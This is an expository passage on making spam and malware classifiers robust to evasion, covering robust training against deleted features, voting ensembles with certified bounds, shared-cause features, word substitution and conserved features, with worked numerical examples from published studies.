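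Even the smaller program required a server with 16 gigabytes of memory for a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, so they also developed an online method that reads one message at a time:

1. Find the deletions that would cause the greatest loss on this message under the current weights.
2. If there is a loss, adjust the weights of the surviving features by a small step in the direction that would improve the decision.
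3. Cut back any weight that has passed the limit.
4. After the last message, average the weights from all the steps.

Training on a message does not strengthen the features that the adversary deletes from it in the first step, so this method also strengthens the features that usually serve as backups.

The advantage of these methods over the earlier one is less clear for spam than for images. In a 2008 conference paper, Dekel and colleagues reported a clear advantage over Globerson and Roweis on Spambase, with 50 training messages and random deletions, but they took the earlier method's figures from its publication. In 2009 they ran an efficient version of that method and simulated an adversary who chose the most valuable features. On Spambase, both kinds of robust training did better than an SVM, and they performed about equally well. This later comparison is more reliable because all the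 methods faced the same data. On the images, where neighboring pixels provide more redundancy, the limit on the largest weight gave clearly better results.

Dekel and colleagues also considered an adversary who replaces features with random noise instead of deleting them. They argue that a filter with enough redundancy should withstand this nearly as well as deletion. The evidence in the surviving features grows in proportion to their number, while independent noise with an average of zero partly cancels out, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of corrupted features. With 400 corrupted features, the typical total would be 20 times the noise in one, not 400 times. This argument does not apply to a spammer who chooses false values that all lower the score.

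None of these experiments models change over time. Dekel and colleagues acknowledge that their adversary does not adapt from month to month, but they discuss a spammer who permanently corrupts one feature after another until the operator needs new features and a new filter. They argue that spreading the weight across features will "slow down the arms-race cycle" and give the operator longer to respond. They infer this from the filter's tolerance of deleted features, and how much time the operator gains depends on the spammer's pace.

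### Averaged filters and random deletions

Existing training programs can be used to spread weight across features. In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) proposed that spam filters should avoid giving too much weight to the features that look best in training and too little to the others. One of their methods trains several linear filters on the same messages, each with a different random selection of features, and averages their weights. This resembles the random subspace method for building groups of classifiers. Because the average of linear filters is also linear, the finished filter runs as fast as a single one.

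Suppose training gives feature 1 a weight of 5 whenever it is available, and gives feature 2 a weight of 1 when feature 1 is also available and 4 when it is not. If each selection includes each feature independently with probability one half, the average weight of feature 1 is ½ × 5 = 2.5, and that of feature 2 is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 4 = 1.25. Averaging therefore reduces the ratio between the two weights from 5 to 2. In a real filter, how much averaging evens out the weights depends on how well the weaker features can replace the strong ones.

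Other methods delete features from the training messages at random. van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, found a way to train on all possible random deletions without generating any altered messages. Suppose that each feature disappears with probability q and that the survivors are scaled up by 1/(1 − q), which keeps the average score unchanged. With a squared loss, the expected loss on one message is

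(w·x − y)² + [q/(1 − q)] Σ (wⱼxⱼ)²

The added term is smaller when the evidence is spread across many features. If a single feature contributes a whole point, the sum of squares is 1, but if ten features contribute 0.1 each, the sum is 0.1. The more features the operator expects to lose, the more this term counts.

Van der Maaten and colleagues object that worst-case methods are complicated, require a lot of computation, and guard against situations that rarely occur. This criticism is fair for ordinary documents but weaker for spam, because some spammers test their messages against filters and can look for the most harmful deletions. Still, random deletion may be the better model of the steady losses across all spam, where features seem to decay mostly in parallel, while worst-case deletion may better describe one spammer who probes a particular filter.

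These results date from 2006 to 2014 and mostly concern linear filters, while much of the newer work on spam detection uses neural networks. Both training approaches have counterparts in neural networks. Dropout deletes inputs or internal signals at random during training, and adversarial training repeatedly attacks the current model and trains it on the altered examples. But in a neural network the effect of deleting one word depends on the others, so sorting the contributions no longer finds the worst K deletions. Developers usually have to rely on approximate attacks, and a model that withstands those may still fail against a better one. The older results remain useful because they show exactly how spreading the weight works, but their error rates are a poor guide to how current filters perform.

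### K as a planning figure

For an operator, K can represent the number of features that a message may lose before a replacement filter is ready. If spammers corrupt one feature every d days, the operator begins to respond s days after deployment, and the response takes r days, then

K = (s + r)/d, rounded down

In the earlier example with a loss every three weeks, the replacement arrives in week 7, so K should be at least 2. With a loss every three days, it arrives on day 31, so K should be at least 10.

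If features decay in parallel, the operator can work with probabilities instead. Suppose each feature lasts a year on average, about the fastest turnover in SpamAssassin's rules, and the replacement filter is ready seven weeks after deployment. The chance that a given feature disappears within those seven weeks is 1 − e^(−7/52), or about 13%. K counts the deletions in one message, so the size of the filter's vocabulary doesn't matter. The average message in Irwin and Friedman's collection matched about nine tests. A message with nine features would lose 1.1 of them on average. If the losses are independent, it would have about a 9% chance of losing more than two and about a 2% chance of losing more than three. Setting K to 3 would therefore cover about 98% of such messages, even if the lost features were always the strongest.

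When features are lost at random, training for the worst-case loss of the same number may be overly cautious. In an experiment on telling the handwritten digits 4 and 7 apart, Globerson and Roweis deleted 50 random pixels from each test image and got the best results when K, the number of worst-case deletions assumed in training, was about 25. Many randomly deleted features hardly matter, so preparing to lose a smaller number of the most important ones can be enough.

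K also has an upper limit. If a spam message has only nine features that count against it and K is 10, the imagined adversary can delete them all, and no choice of weights for them can help. When the planning formula gives a K that is too high, the operator has to respond faster or find more features.

The studies chose K by trying several values on validation mail, and the chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues' book recommends K = 0, an ordinary SVM, if that makes the fewest errors. This can mislead an operator who validates on mail from the same period as the training data, because that mail has not yet lost any features. Mail from a later period is better but imperfect because, as Kolcz and Teo pointed out, spammers designed the spam in any collection to evade the filters in use at the time, so it doesn't show how they would attack the new one. It seems safer to set K from the response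 time and the expected rate of feature loss, then use validation mail to measure how much accuracy that choice sacrifices.

### The price on untouched mail

Spreading the weight can make a filter worse at recognizing unaltered spam. For example, a blocklisted link may be enough by itself to identify a message as spam. If robust training reduces the link's weight below the threshold, the filter will miss messages that have no other suspicious feature, unless the operator lowers the threshold and accepts more false positives.

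The experiments on real spam show little sign of this loss of accuracy, and in two of them the robust filter was more accurate even without deletions. But the conditions favored the robust filter. Globerson and Roweis trained on only 50 messages, so an ordinary SVM was likely to overfit, and the larger test used different people's inboxes for training and testing. According to the chapter that reports the larger test, robust training can reduce accuracy when there is plenty of training data or when no features disappear. A large provider with a new filter meets both conditions. Lowd and Meek's comparison, which used plenty of training data, also suggests a loss, since the filter with more extreme weights was more accurate on untouched mail. The two filters were trained by different methods, however, so the spread of the weights may not explain the whole difference.

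Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often the filter would otherwise fail. Suppose that a filter with concentrated weights misses 2% of spam while it works, that one with spread weights misses 3%, and that either misses 50% after it fails. If the operator responds only at failure, the earlier example has the concentrated filter out of action for 40% of the time and the spread one for 16%. Over the whole cycle they miss

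- 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 50% = 21.2% for concentrated weights
- 0.84 × 3% + 0.16 × 50% = 10.5% for spread weights

Spreading the weight would not help an operator who replaced the filter every month. At that pace of loss, neither filter would fail before its replacement, so spreading the weight would only raise the share of missed spam from 2% to 3%.

These rates are invented because the studies report only overall error or accuracy, in some cases with a measure averaged over all thresholds. An operator deciding whether to use a robust filter would need to know how much more unaltered spam it misses than a standard filter when both block the same very small share of legitimate mail.

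## Voting among classifiers that see different features

A linear filter adds all its evidence into one score. If a feature can take large values, a spammer who fakes it can outweigh all the others, even if training has spread the weights evenly. Voting limits this damage. The operator divides the features into groups, trains a separate base classifier on each group, and blocks a message if most of the classifiers label it as spam. A corrupted feature can then change only the votes of the classifiers that use it, however extreme its value.

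Mesterharm and colleagues worked out how much corruption such a vote can withstand. Their adversary can change a limited number of features in each message to any value, whereas Globerson and Roweis's adversary can only set them to zero. The operator gets no labels after training, so the filter has to cope with the changes without being retrained. The base classifiers can come from any learning method.

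### The margin of votes

The margin of votes is the number of base classifiers that vote for the correct label minus the number that vote for the most popular wrong one. Suppose 20 of 25 base classifiers label a spam message as spam and 5 label it as legitimate, for a margin of 15. If a spammer corrupts one of the 20 and flips its vote, the margin falls by 2. Corrupting c base classifiers therefore lowers the margin by at most 2c. The filter still catches this message if the spammer corrupts seven classifiers, which leaves a vote of at least 13 to 12, but the message may get through if the spammer corrupts eight.

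An operator can use this to calculate a worst-case error rate from clean test mail, without simulating an attack. The calculation counts the test messages whose margin is 2c or less, since those are the only ones that c corrupted base classifiers could bring to a tie or a wrong decision. If there are m test messages, Mesterharm and colleagues prove that

P(error rate under attack > share of test messages with margin ≤ 2c, plus ε) ≤ exp(−2mε²)

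With 10,000 test messages, for example, there is at most a 1% chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured share by more than 1.5 percentage points. The proof uses the same reasoning as an opinion poll. Each clean message either has a margin of 2c or less or does not, so a large random sample gives a good estimate of the share that do.

The base classifiers don't have to make their mistakes independently, because the calculation uses their actual votes. But the test messages must be a fair sample of future mail as it would be without the adversary's changes, so ordinary drift can invalidate the bound. The bound is also pessimistic in assuming that every corrupted base classifier votes wrongly, when many would still vote correctly after losing one word. And it lets the adversary alter legitimate mail. An operator who worries only about spammers could apply the 2c reduction to spam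 alone. (A shrinking margin can also warn the operator that spammers have begun to corrupt features.)

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) extends the argument to training data. If no two base classifiers share a feature, an attacker who alters one feature can change only one vote, even by altering it in every training message and in the message to be classified. Each decision is therefore safe as long as the number of corrupted features is no more than half its margin of votes. This is useful when padded spam enters the training set and gives innocent words the wrong weights, although real padding usually affects many words at once. The main guarantee also assumes that the training labels are correct.

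### Nine groups or thirty-one

Suppose n features are divided into groups of k, with no feature in more than one group and one base classifier per group. There are then n/k classifiers, and corrupting l features spoils at most l of them. A majority stays intact as long as l is less than n/(2k), so the operator has to halve the size of each group to double the number of corrupted features the vote can tolerate.

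Mesterharm and colleagues give an example with 900 features split into nine groups of 100, with one base classifier for each group. If the spammer corrupts four features, at least five of the nine classifiers are unaffected, and the majority vote is correct if all of the unaffected classifiers are correct. With 31 groups of about 29 features, the filter could tolerate 15 corrupted features, again if all of the unaffected classifiers are correct.

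The condition is harder to meet with 31 groups because each base classifier has less evidence. If only 20 of the 31 classify a message correctly, the margin is 9 and the message can withstand four corruptions, the same number as with nine base classifiers that are all correct. The smaller groups protect a message better than that only if at least 21 of the 31 classifiers are correct.

Hammoudeh and Lowd measured this trade-off on two prediction problems, counting a prediction as correct if it was close enough to the true value. On house prices, with 352 features, 84.6% of predictions were correct when the typical prediction could withstand one corrupted feature, and 65.5% when it could withstand three. On temperatures, with 128 features, the share fell from 85.3% at one corrupted feature to 76.1% at four.

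Hammoudeh and Lowd advise dividing the features so that each group carries about the same amount of information, since every wrong vote cancels a right one. They also advise keeping features together if they are informative mainly in combination, because no base classifier can use a combination split across groups. When the operator knows little about the features, a random division into equal groups is a reasonable start. Mesterharm and colleagues suggest that the operator could also measure how informative each feature is and distribute the most informative ones evenly.

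### Groups that overlap

A feature can also belong to several groups. In the extreme case, the operator would train a base classifier on every possible group of k features. When the adversary corrupts l features, the share of base classifiers that remain intact is

[(n − k)/n] × [(n − k − 1)/(n − 1)] × … × [(n − k − l + 1)/(n − l + 1)]

This design tolerates somewhat more corruption than disjoint groups do, because some of the base classifiers that use a newly corrupted feature are already spoiled. When n is much larger than k, the limit rises from about 0.5 × n/k corrupted features to about 0.69 × n/k. The table gives both limits for the 900 features, again assuming that every intact base classifier is right.

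| Features per base classifier | Corrupted features tolerated, disjoint groups | Corrupted features tolerated, all possible groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5 |
| About 29 | 15 | 20 |

Mesterharm and colleagues prove that if each base classifier uses at least k features, no collection can guarantee a larger share of classifiers free of corrupted features than one with a classifier for every possible set of k features. But there are about 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 100 features from 900, too many to train a classifier on each. The random subspace method instead trains classifiers on a random sample of these sets, such as 500.

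Random sampling puts some features in more groups than others. With 500 random groups of 100 features, the average feature is in about 56 groups, but the most used of the 900 is likely to be in nearly 80. A spammer who knew the groups would corrupt that feature first. Mesterharm and colleagues therefore recommend a different method against a strong adversary. One option, which they had not yet fully tested, is to start with one group and make each new group by replacing every feature with the next one on the list, going back to the start after the last. Every feature then belongs to the same number of groups. The guarantee is the same as with disjoint groups, and the operator can choose the group size more freely, but may have to train as many base classifiers as there are features.

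In practice, whether the feature groups overlap seems to matter less than how well the features are divided. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that overlapping groups sometimes did slightly better than random disjoint ones, but often did worse than disjoint groups designed for the data.

Newer versions of the random subspace method need only one trained model. As *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) describes it, the model classifies many copies of the same text, each with all but a random selection of words masked, and the most common label wins. The formula for overlapping groups applies here too. If a message has 100 words and each copy shows 10, changing six words leaves about 52% of the copies unaffected, but changing seven leaves only 47%. The drawback is that the model has to classify each message many times, sometimes more than 1,000.

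### How much corruption real data can absorb

Mesterharm and colleagues tested voting on eight data sets, none of them email. They compared a vote among random forests with a single random forest that used all the features. The simulated adversary tended to pick informative features and moved each one to an extreme value on the opposite side of its average. This attack is weaker than a search for the most harmful combination.

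One task was to tell whether a printed Arial character was italic, using 409 features. With the features split into 25 disjoint groups, the error rate on clean data was about 6%. At least 18 of the 25 base classifiers were right about roughly 90% of the characters, so corrupting five features could not raise the error rate above 10%. With 35 corrupted features, voting still did much better than the single forest against the simulated adversary.

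Another data set had 115 features of network traffic, and the task was to detect botnet attacks. Voting tolerated roughly twice as many corrupted features as the single forest before making many errors. Beyond 20 corrupted features, the accuracy of voting fell quickly too. By then each base classifier had only six features, so this data must be highly redundant.

Voting brought only small gains on two data sets with fewer features. The first task was to predict a person's marital status from 68 features in census records. Error on clean data rose so fast with the number of groups that Mesterharm and colleagues used only three disjoint groups, which can guarantee a correct majority against only one corrupted feature. Voting was less accurate than the single forest classifier on clean records but more accurate as soon as the corruption began. The second task was to predict the type of forest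 on a piece of land from 54 features. Voting helped when one or two features were corrupted, but with more, every method did worse than always guessing the most common type.

Mesterharm and colleagues tried nine different numbers of disjoint groups and reported the one that gave the best results. An operator has to choose the number before the attack and may choose a worse one. Random subspaces usually did slightly better than disjoint groups, as expected when the adversary doesn't exploit the most used features.

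In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) tested voting on spam against a much stronger adversary. They used the Spambase collection, which has 57 features. To protect against b corrupted features, they divided the features into 2b + 1 disjoint groups and trained a small decision tree on each. They repeated this with new random divisions until they had about 100 trees, then searched for the most harmful changes to each message. The table shows the share of messages each method classified correctly.

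| Method | No changes | One feature changed | Two features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| Random subspaces | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| 3 disjoint groups | 93% | 81% | 34% |
| 5 disjoint groups | 91% | 83% | 72% |
| 11 disjoint groups | 86% | 83% | 77% |

Voting provides little protection unless the base classifiers rely on different features. The random forest takes a vote among about 100 trees, but every tree can use any feature, so the best features appear in many of them. When the features are divided into three groups, with one tree per group, two corrupted features can spoil two of the three trees in each division, and accuracy collapses. With 11 groups, most trees remain intact after five corruptions, but the trees are weaker, and accuracy on uncorrupted messages is 10 points below the random forest's. Only 26 of Spambase's features contribute much to a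 forest's decisions, so each of the 11 groups gets little more than two on average. The test probably exaggerates the damage in real mail, because it also let the adversary alter legitimate messages.

### When there is no spare evidence

Voting cannot help if the evidence is not redundant. Mesterharm and colleagues illustrate this with a conjunction of three terms, in which a message is spam only if three particular features are all present, and no other feature carries any evidence. If the operator divides the features into disjoint groups, at most one base classifier has all three, and the rest can hardly do better than guess.

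Larger, overlapping groups don't solve the problem. If there are 1,000 features, a random group of k contains all three with probability about (k/1,000)³. This exceeds one half only when k is more than 793, so the filter needs groups this large to work on clean mail. But each feature is then in over 79% of the groups, so corrupting a single one spoils most of the votes.

No other method could do better here, because a spammer who deletes one of the three features produces a message that looks exactly like legitimate mail. The operator can only look for new features.

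The example also suggests that an operator can test for redundancy before an attack by making the groups smaller and measuring the vote's accuracy on clean mail. If the vote stays accurate, many separate sets of features must each carry enough evidence. If accuracy falls quickly, as it did with the census records, the decision depends on a few features or on combinations of them. Mesterharm and colleagues add that learning methods that use as few features as possible may remove redundancy in the data. The very small filters that Sculley and Cormack built would therefore be poor candidates for this kind of protection.

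### Blocking a message on a single vote

*Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009) divides SpamAssassin's tests among several classifiers and blocks a message if any one of them, rather than a majority, labels it as spam. A spammer then has to evade every classifier that recognizes the message. If 11 classifiers that share no features all recognize it as spam, evasion takes at least 11 deletions, while a majority rule could fail after six.

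If any one classifier can block a message, a single false alarm is enough to block legitimate mail. If each of 11 base classifiers wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate mail and their mistakes are independent, together they block about 1.1% of it. To limit this, Biggio and colleagues trained the base classifiers as if blocking a legitimate message were 1,000 times as bad as missing spam, compared with 100 times for a single filter.

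The experiments used mail that one server received between April and July 2007, about a third of it legitimate. One ensemble had three base classifiers and the other had 11. Each ensemble included SpamAssassin's text classifier, and the rest of its base classifiers were linear SVMs, among which about 540 other tests were divided at random. For comparison, a single SVM was trained on all the tests, including those based on the text classifier.

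Without an attack, the single SVM caught more spam than the ensembles and misclassified less legitimate mail. When the spammer could evade the most useful feature in each message, the single SVM missed about 70% of spam, while the ensembles missed between 35% and 45%, which is still high. Because the base classifiers used disjoint features, evading one feature could defeat only one of them. The spam that the ensembles missed because of the attack had therefore been recognized by only one base classifier. Much of the spam had less redundancy than the number of base classifiers would suggest.

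Averaged over messages, the ensembles were up to twice as hard to evade as the single SVM. Biggio and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight, but the single SVM did two to three times better on their own scale, on which a 1% false positive rate counts as much as missing all the spam. An operator would accept that trade only if they expected frequent evasion.

The same study also simulated an operator who keeps adding new tests to SpamAssassin. The filter started with 119 tests and gained 100 more at each of five updates, while its existing scores and threshold stayed the same. The spammer followed the strategy from Dalvi and colleagues' game, with a penalty proportional to the number of points removed from a message's score. As the filter grew, the penalty became too large to justify evasion for some messages. In the later updates, the new tests caught most of the spam tailored to the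 previous version. This supports adding new evidence instead of only redistributing the old, though Biggio and colleagues added the tests in alphabetical order rather than the order in which developers wrote them.

Detectors built separately may still share a weakness. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) combined whole detectors of text-message spam, and one of its rules flagged a message even if only a minority of them recognized it as spam. This rule caught all the unaltered spam and worked well against visible changes such as extra spaces or swapped characters. It did less well against some changes that readers cannot see, such as replacing letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet. The spam figures don't measure how many legitimate messages would be blocked by a rule that flags messages so readily. Studies of network intrusion detection have had similarly mixed results,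 which *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) attributes partly to differences in how diverse the ensembles were.

### Whether bagging and random subspaces even out the weights

An operator can also average the weights of linear classifiers, as Kolcz and Teo proposed, but then each base classifier's influence is no longer limited to one vote. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, tested whether two standard ways of building ensembles, the random subspace method and bagging, spread the weights more evenly. Bagging gives every base classifier all the features but trains each on a different random sample of the messages, drawn with replacement. A strong feature might then lose some weight because some samples lack the messages that make it look strong.

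They measured evenness on a scale from 0, where one feature has all the weight, to 1, where all weights are equal. If F(k) is the share of the total weight, ignoring signs, that belongs to the k largest weights, the measure is

E = 2/(n − 1) × [n − F(1) − F(2) − … − F(n)]

Filter B scores 1 and filter A scores about 0.32. The experiments used the same mail collection as the 2009 study. One set of filters used 20,000 words as features and the other used 549 SpamAssassin tests. The ranges in the table cover ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 base classifiers with different sample or group sizes.

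| Features and learning method | Single classifier | Bagging | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.33–0.35 | 0.26–0.34 |
| Words, SVM | 0.23 | 0.25–0.27 | 0.19–0.25 |
| SpamAssassin tests, logistic regression | 0.20 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.21–0.29 |
| SpamAssassin tests, SVM | 0.15 | 0.13–0.16 | 0.18–0.43 |

With words as features, bagging always made the weights somewhat more even, and the filters became harder to evade and lost no accuracy on clean mail. Random subspaces helped logistic regression slightly, except in ensembles of only five classifiers. They never made the SVM harder to evade, even when they spread its weights a little more evenly.

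The results were nearly reversed with SpamAssassin's tests. Bagging made little difference, while random subspaces usually made the filters harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues suggest that this is because nine tests, all based on the text classifier, were far stronger than the rest. Every base classifier in a bagged ensemble can use those nine, but many classifiers in a random subspace ensemble get few or none of them, so the ensemble gives more weight to the other tests.

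This evenness reduced detection of unaltered spam. Averaged over false positive rates from 0 to 10%, the single SVM missed 1.7% of it, and the worst random subspace ensemble missed 4.8%. SpamAssassin's default weights, which its developers adjust by hand, scored 0.60 for evenness and missed 2.6%. These weights were much harder to evade than the single classifiers, and harder than the bagged ensembles. Only the random subspace ensembles matched them, mainly when the spammer could change many features.

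Biggio and colleagues also varied how much the spammer knew. They counted how many words a spammer had to change in each message before a single logistic regression filter based on words missed 20% of spam, by the same average. It took fewer than 20 changes if the spammer knew all the weights, more than 60 with only a rough idea of them, and more than 400 if the spammer chose words at random. SpamAssassin's default weights lost their advantage against the less informed spammers. The single classifiers did about as well when the spammer had a rough idea of the weights, and better when the changes were random.

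## Features that fail together and features that are costly to change

The guarantees for voting and the value K in robust training are both stated as a number of corrupted features. But many features of a spam message come from a single choice by the spammer, such as a template, a mailing program or a network of hijacked computers. Changing that choice can remove all of those features at once, so the filter has less redundancy than the number of features suggests.

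### A hundred features from five choices

Suppose a filter gives each of 100 features a weight of 1 and blocks any message that scores 40 or more. Unaltered spam has all 100, so a spammer who could remove features one at a time would need 61 deletions. Suppose instead that the features come from five of the spammer's choices (the template, the mailing program, the sending network, the website behind the link and the payment service), with 20 features from each. Changing one choice then removes 20 points. After three changes the score is 40 and the filter still blocks the message, but a fourth lowers the score to 20 and the message gets through. A lower threshold could make a fifth change necessary but never a sixth, because five changes remove all 100 features.

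The table compares this filter with one whose 100 features really are separate. T is the average life of a feature or, in the last column, of a choice.

| | 100 separate features | 100 features from 5 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Changes needed to get past the filter | 61 | 4 |
| Lifetime with one change every three weeks | 183 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Chance of failure within T/2, losses in parallel | About 1 in 100,000 | 8% |

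Measuring lifetimes in changes somewhat understates how long the second filter would last, since finding a new payment service usually takes longer than misspelling a word. Even so, an operator who planned for 61 changes would be badly unprepared if the filter lasted only four.

Shared causes also weaken voting. Suppose the operator divides the 100 features at random into 25 groups of four. By the n/k rule, the vote should tolerate 12 corrupted features. A new mailing program removes 20 features, which are spread across about 15 groups on average. That single change is enough to break the guarantee. If each group contains only features that share a cause, the same change affects five groups, and a majority stays intact even after two such changes. Random division is a poor default when the operator knows which features share a cause.

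Robust training has a similar problem. K would have to be 20 to cover one new mailing program, but the training would then also guard against losing the 20 strongest features from any mixture of choices, which might make the filter less accurate.

### Swapping one word for another

Spammers also benefit from redundancy, because they can say the same thing in different ways. They can replace "money" with "cash", or write "claerance" and expect most readers to understand "clearance". Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), call this cross-substitution and show why it is especially dangerous for filters with few features.

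Operators often drop features to save computation or to avoid fitting chance patterns in the training mail. Suppose a filter has positive weights for both "money" and "cash". A spammer who replaces "money" with "cash" removes one piece of evidence but adds another, so the score changes little. If the operator has dropped "cash" because it was less common in spam, the same swap lowers the score by the full weight of "money".

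Earlier models overestimate the effort needed to evade a filter. Lowd and Meek's measure, for example, counts replacing "money" with "cash" as two changes. Li and Vorobeychik instead group each feature with its possible substitutes in an equivalence class, and their measure doesn't count swaps within a class. In a simulation on Enron's mail, attacks took much less effort by this measure, and the difference grew with the size of the classes.

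Li and Vorobeychik then trained four kinds of classifier with different numbers of features, from 5 to 1,000 on the Enron mail. They kept the features whose frequencies differed most between spam and legitimate mail, and simulated a spammer with limits on queries and total changes. On unaltered mail, error was usually lowest with a moderate number of features. Under attack, the best number tended to be higher. Designers usually balance the error from having too few features to describe the data against the error from having too many for the amount of training data. Li and Vorobeychik add evasion as a third source of error, which favors keeping more features.

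A simpler remedy replaces all the words in an equivalence class with one combined feature, which is 1 if the message contains any of them. Replacing "money" with "cash" then leaves the feature unchanged. On the Enron mail, this method often did significantly better than two existing methods designed for adversaries, but it did relatively poorly on the Ling-Spam collection. A misspelling such as "claerance" may be stronger evidence of spam than the correct word, but the combined feature doesn't distinguish them. Merging also protects only against substitutes the operator has thought of.

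The second remedy treats training as a game in which the operator chooses the weights first and each spammer then looks for a way to evade them with little change to the message. To make the calculation manageable, Li and Vorobeychik grouped the spam into 100 clusters and let one imagined spammer represent each. The program chooses weights, computes the spammers' attacks on them, adds those attacks to its list and chooses again, until it finds no new attacks. Despite an L1 penalty, the program kept more features when the spammers had more queries. This method had lower error than all the alternatives on all three datasets. It had an advantage in the test, however, because the simulated spammers used the same kind of search as those in training.

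Li and Vorobeychik (2018) report that the approach also tolerates mistaken assumptions about the adversary. They propose a simpler procedure, a form of adversarial training, that performs nearly as well, handles larger problems, and works with any learning method.

Designers still group substitutes. *GCC-Spam* (Wang, Xu and Pan, 2025) represents each Chinese character by an average over characters that look or sound similar, because spammers often swap them. With this grouping alone, the detector classified 94.0% of messages correctly but wrongly flagged 13% of the legitimate ones. Additional training, partly on artificially disguised spam, raised accuracy to 97.5% and lowered the false positive rate to about 4%, on a larger test set. That rate would still be far too high for a filter that discards mail.

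### Choosing features for accuracy and security

An operator who has to limit the number of features can choose them with the spammer in mind. The method of Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, looks for the set of features θ, of a given size, that maximizes

G(θ) + λS(θ)

Here G is the filter's accuracy on unaltered mail, S is its hardness of evasion, and λ determines how much accuracy the operator would give up for security. For spam, the method starts with no features. In each round, it tries adding each remaining feature in turn, training a filter and simulating attacks on it each time, and then keeps the feature that gives the highest total.

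Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 2007 collection of about 75,000 messages, after reducing the vocabulary from more than 20,000 words to 500. They set λ to 0.5 after preliminary tests in which they let detection of unaltered spam fall by at most one percentage point. With 100 to 400 features, the resulting filter caught about as much unaltered spam as one whose features they had chosen for accuracy alone. When spammers changed words, it caught significantly more spam than the other filter at a false positive rate of 1%. This held whether the spammers knew the filter's weights or attacked an imitation they had trained on 500 messages.

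The improved filter was still vulnerable. A spammer who knew which features it used could evade it almost every time by changing up to 20 words in a message, even with only the imitation to work from. The method is also slow, because the first round alone involves training and attacking hundreds of filters, though an operator can do this before deployment.

Calculating the evenness of a filter's weights is much quicker than simulating attacks, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether evenness could replace the simulations. Across 200 linear filters, each trained on 200 examples, evenness and hardness of evasion were almost uncorrelated. Zhang and colleagues suggest that evenness fails because it ignores the data. For example, a filter might have perfectly even weights on 100 words and block messages that contain at least four of them, but a spam message with only five of the words needs just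 two deletions to get through. Evenness often rose with hardness in the ensembles that Biggio and colleagues tested, but an operator should measure hardness on real spam instead of inferring it from the weights.

Zhang and colleagues calculate hardness of evasion by counting every changed word separately, so their measure has the same weakness as the count of 61 deletions in the earlier example. An operator who knows which features share a cause could instead count the imagined spammer's choices, giving more weight to those that cost money.

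### Features an attacker cannot drop

Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to malicious PDF files, where an attacker can easily add objects but can't easily remove them. The method then mainly selected features with higher values in malicious files, since the attacker couldn't lower them. In *Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues looked directly for features that an attacker must keep for the attack to work, which they call conserved features.

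SL2013 detects malicious files using 6,087 binary features. Each feature records whether a file contains a particular structural path, the chain of references that leads to one of the file's objects. An attack program called EvadeML deleted, inserted and swapped objects at random, kept the most promising versions, and checked in a sandbox (an isolated test system) that they still did harm. EvadeML got past SL2013 with 84 of 100 malicious files.

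To find the conserved features, Tong and colleagues deleted each object from a malicious file in turn and opened the modified file in the sandbox. If the harmful behavior stopped, they put the object's path on a list. They then replaced each listed object with one from a harmless file, and removed its path from the list if the behavior continued. They repeated this for 40 files and combined the results, which left eight paths. Most lead to embedded JavaScript code or to the instruction that runs it when someone opens the file.

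The table shows how often different versions of the detector resisted EvadeML. The last column gives the chance that, on unaltered files, the detector rates a random malicious file as more suspicious than a random harmless one.

| Features and training | Attacks resisted | Accuracy of ranking, unaltered files |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,087 features, ordinary training | 16% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 features chosen statistically with an L1 penalty | 20% | Over 99% |
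| 8 conserved features only | 100% | Just under 95% |
| All features, retrained on imagined feature changes | 60% | Over 99% |
| The same, with the conserved features held fixed | 87% | Over 99% |
| The same, plus imitations of harmless files | 94% | Over 99% |
| All features, retrained on files EvadeML had altered | 96% | Over 99.9% |

The eight statistically chosen features gave good accuracy but almost no protection. This is partly because statistics could not distinguish two paths that always appeared together in the training data, even though attackers could delete one and had to keep the other. Similarly, features that always occur together in old spam may not share a cause, so a spammer may be able to drop one without the other.

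The eight conserved features scored perfectly almost by definition, and the detector that used only them did poorly at low false positive rates. A better compromise was to keep all the features and hold the conserved ones fixed during training. Without that restriction, the imagined attacker deleted parts that a real attack needs, so the detector was trained against files that could no longer do harm. The deletion models of Globerson and Roweis and of Dekel and colleagues could have the same flaw with spam if they let the adversary delete a message's only link.

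These results come from one detector and one attack program. The conserved features also share causes. For example, deleting the instruction that runs the code also removes two other paths beneath it. An attack that didn't use JavaScript might lack most of the eight features.

Spam has fewer conserved features than malware. An advertisement needs some way for the reader to respond, but almost any link will do. Spammers therefore find it hard to leave out links altogether, but a link is weak evidence of spam because legitimate mail has links too. A particular web address can be strong evidence, but the spammer can replace it. Operators also need features that are expensive for spammers to change.

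### Evidence from an account's surroundings

Facebook used the behavior of other accounts as a source of features that spammers can't easily change. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for detecting accounts used for spam, scams and other abuse. A direct feature describes the account itself, such as its age or the number of friend requests it has sent. A deep feature summarizes direct features of the people, groups, devices and internet addresses connected to the account, such as the average age of its friends' accounts. A spammer can easily send fewer friend requests but can't control how many the account's friends send.

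The system usually follows an account's connections for two steps and calculates more than 20,000 features per account. For each feature, it samples at most 50 neighbors and summarizes them with averages, percentiles and similar statistics. It uses no direct features of the account it is examining. In an experimental spam detector, one direct feature, whether the user had posted a link, dominated the decision and caused a huge number of false positives. A spammer who discovered this could also have evaded the detector by putting the web address in a picture.

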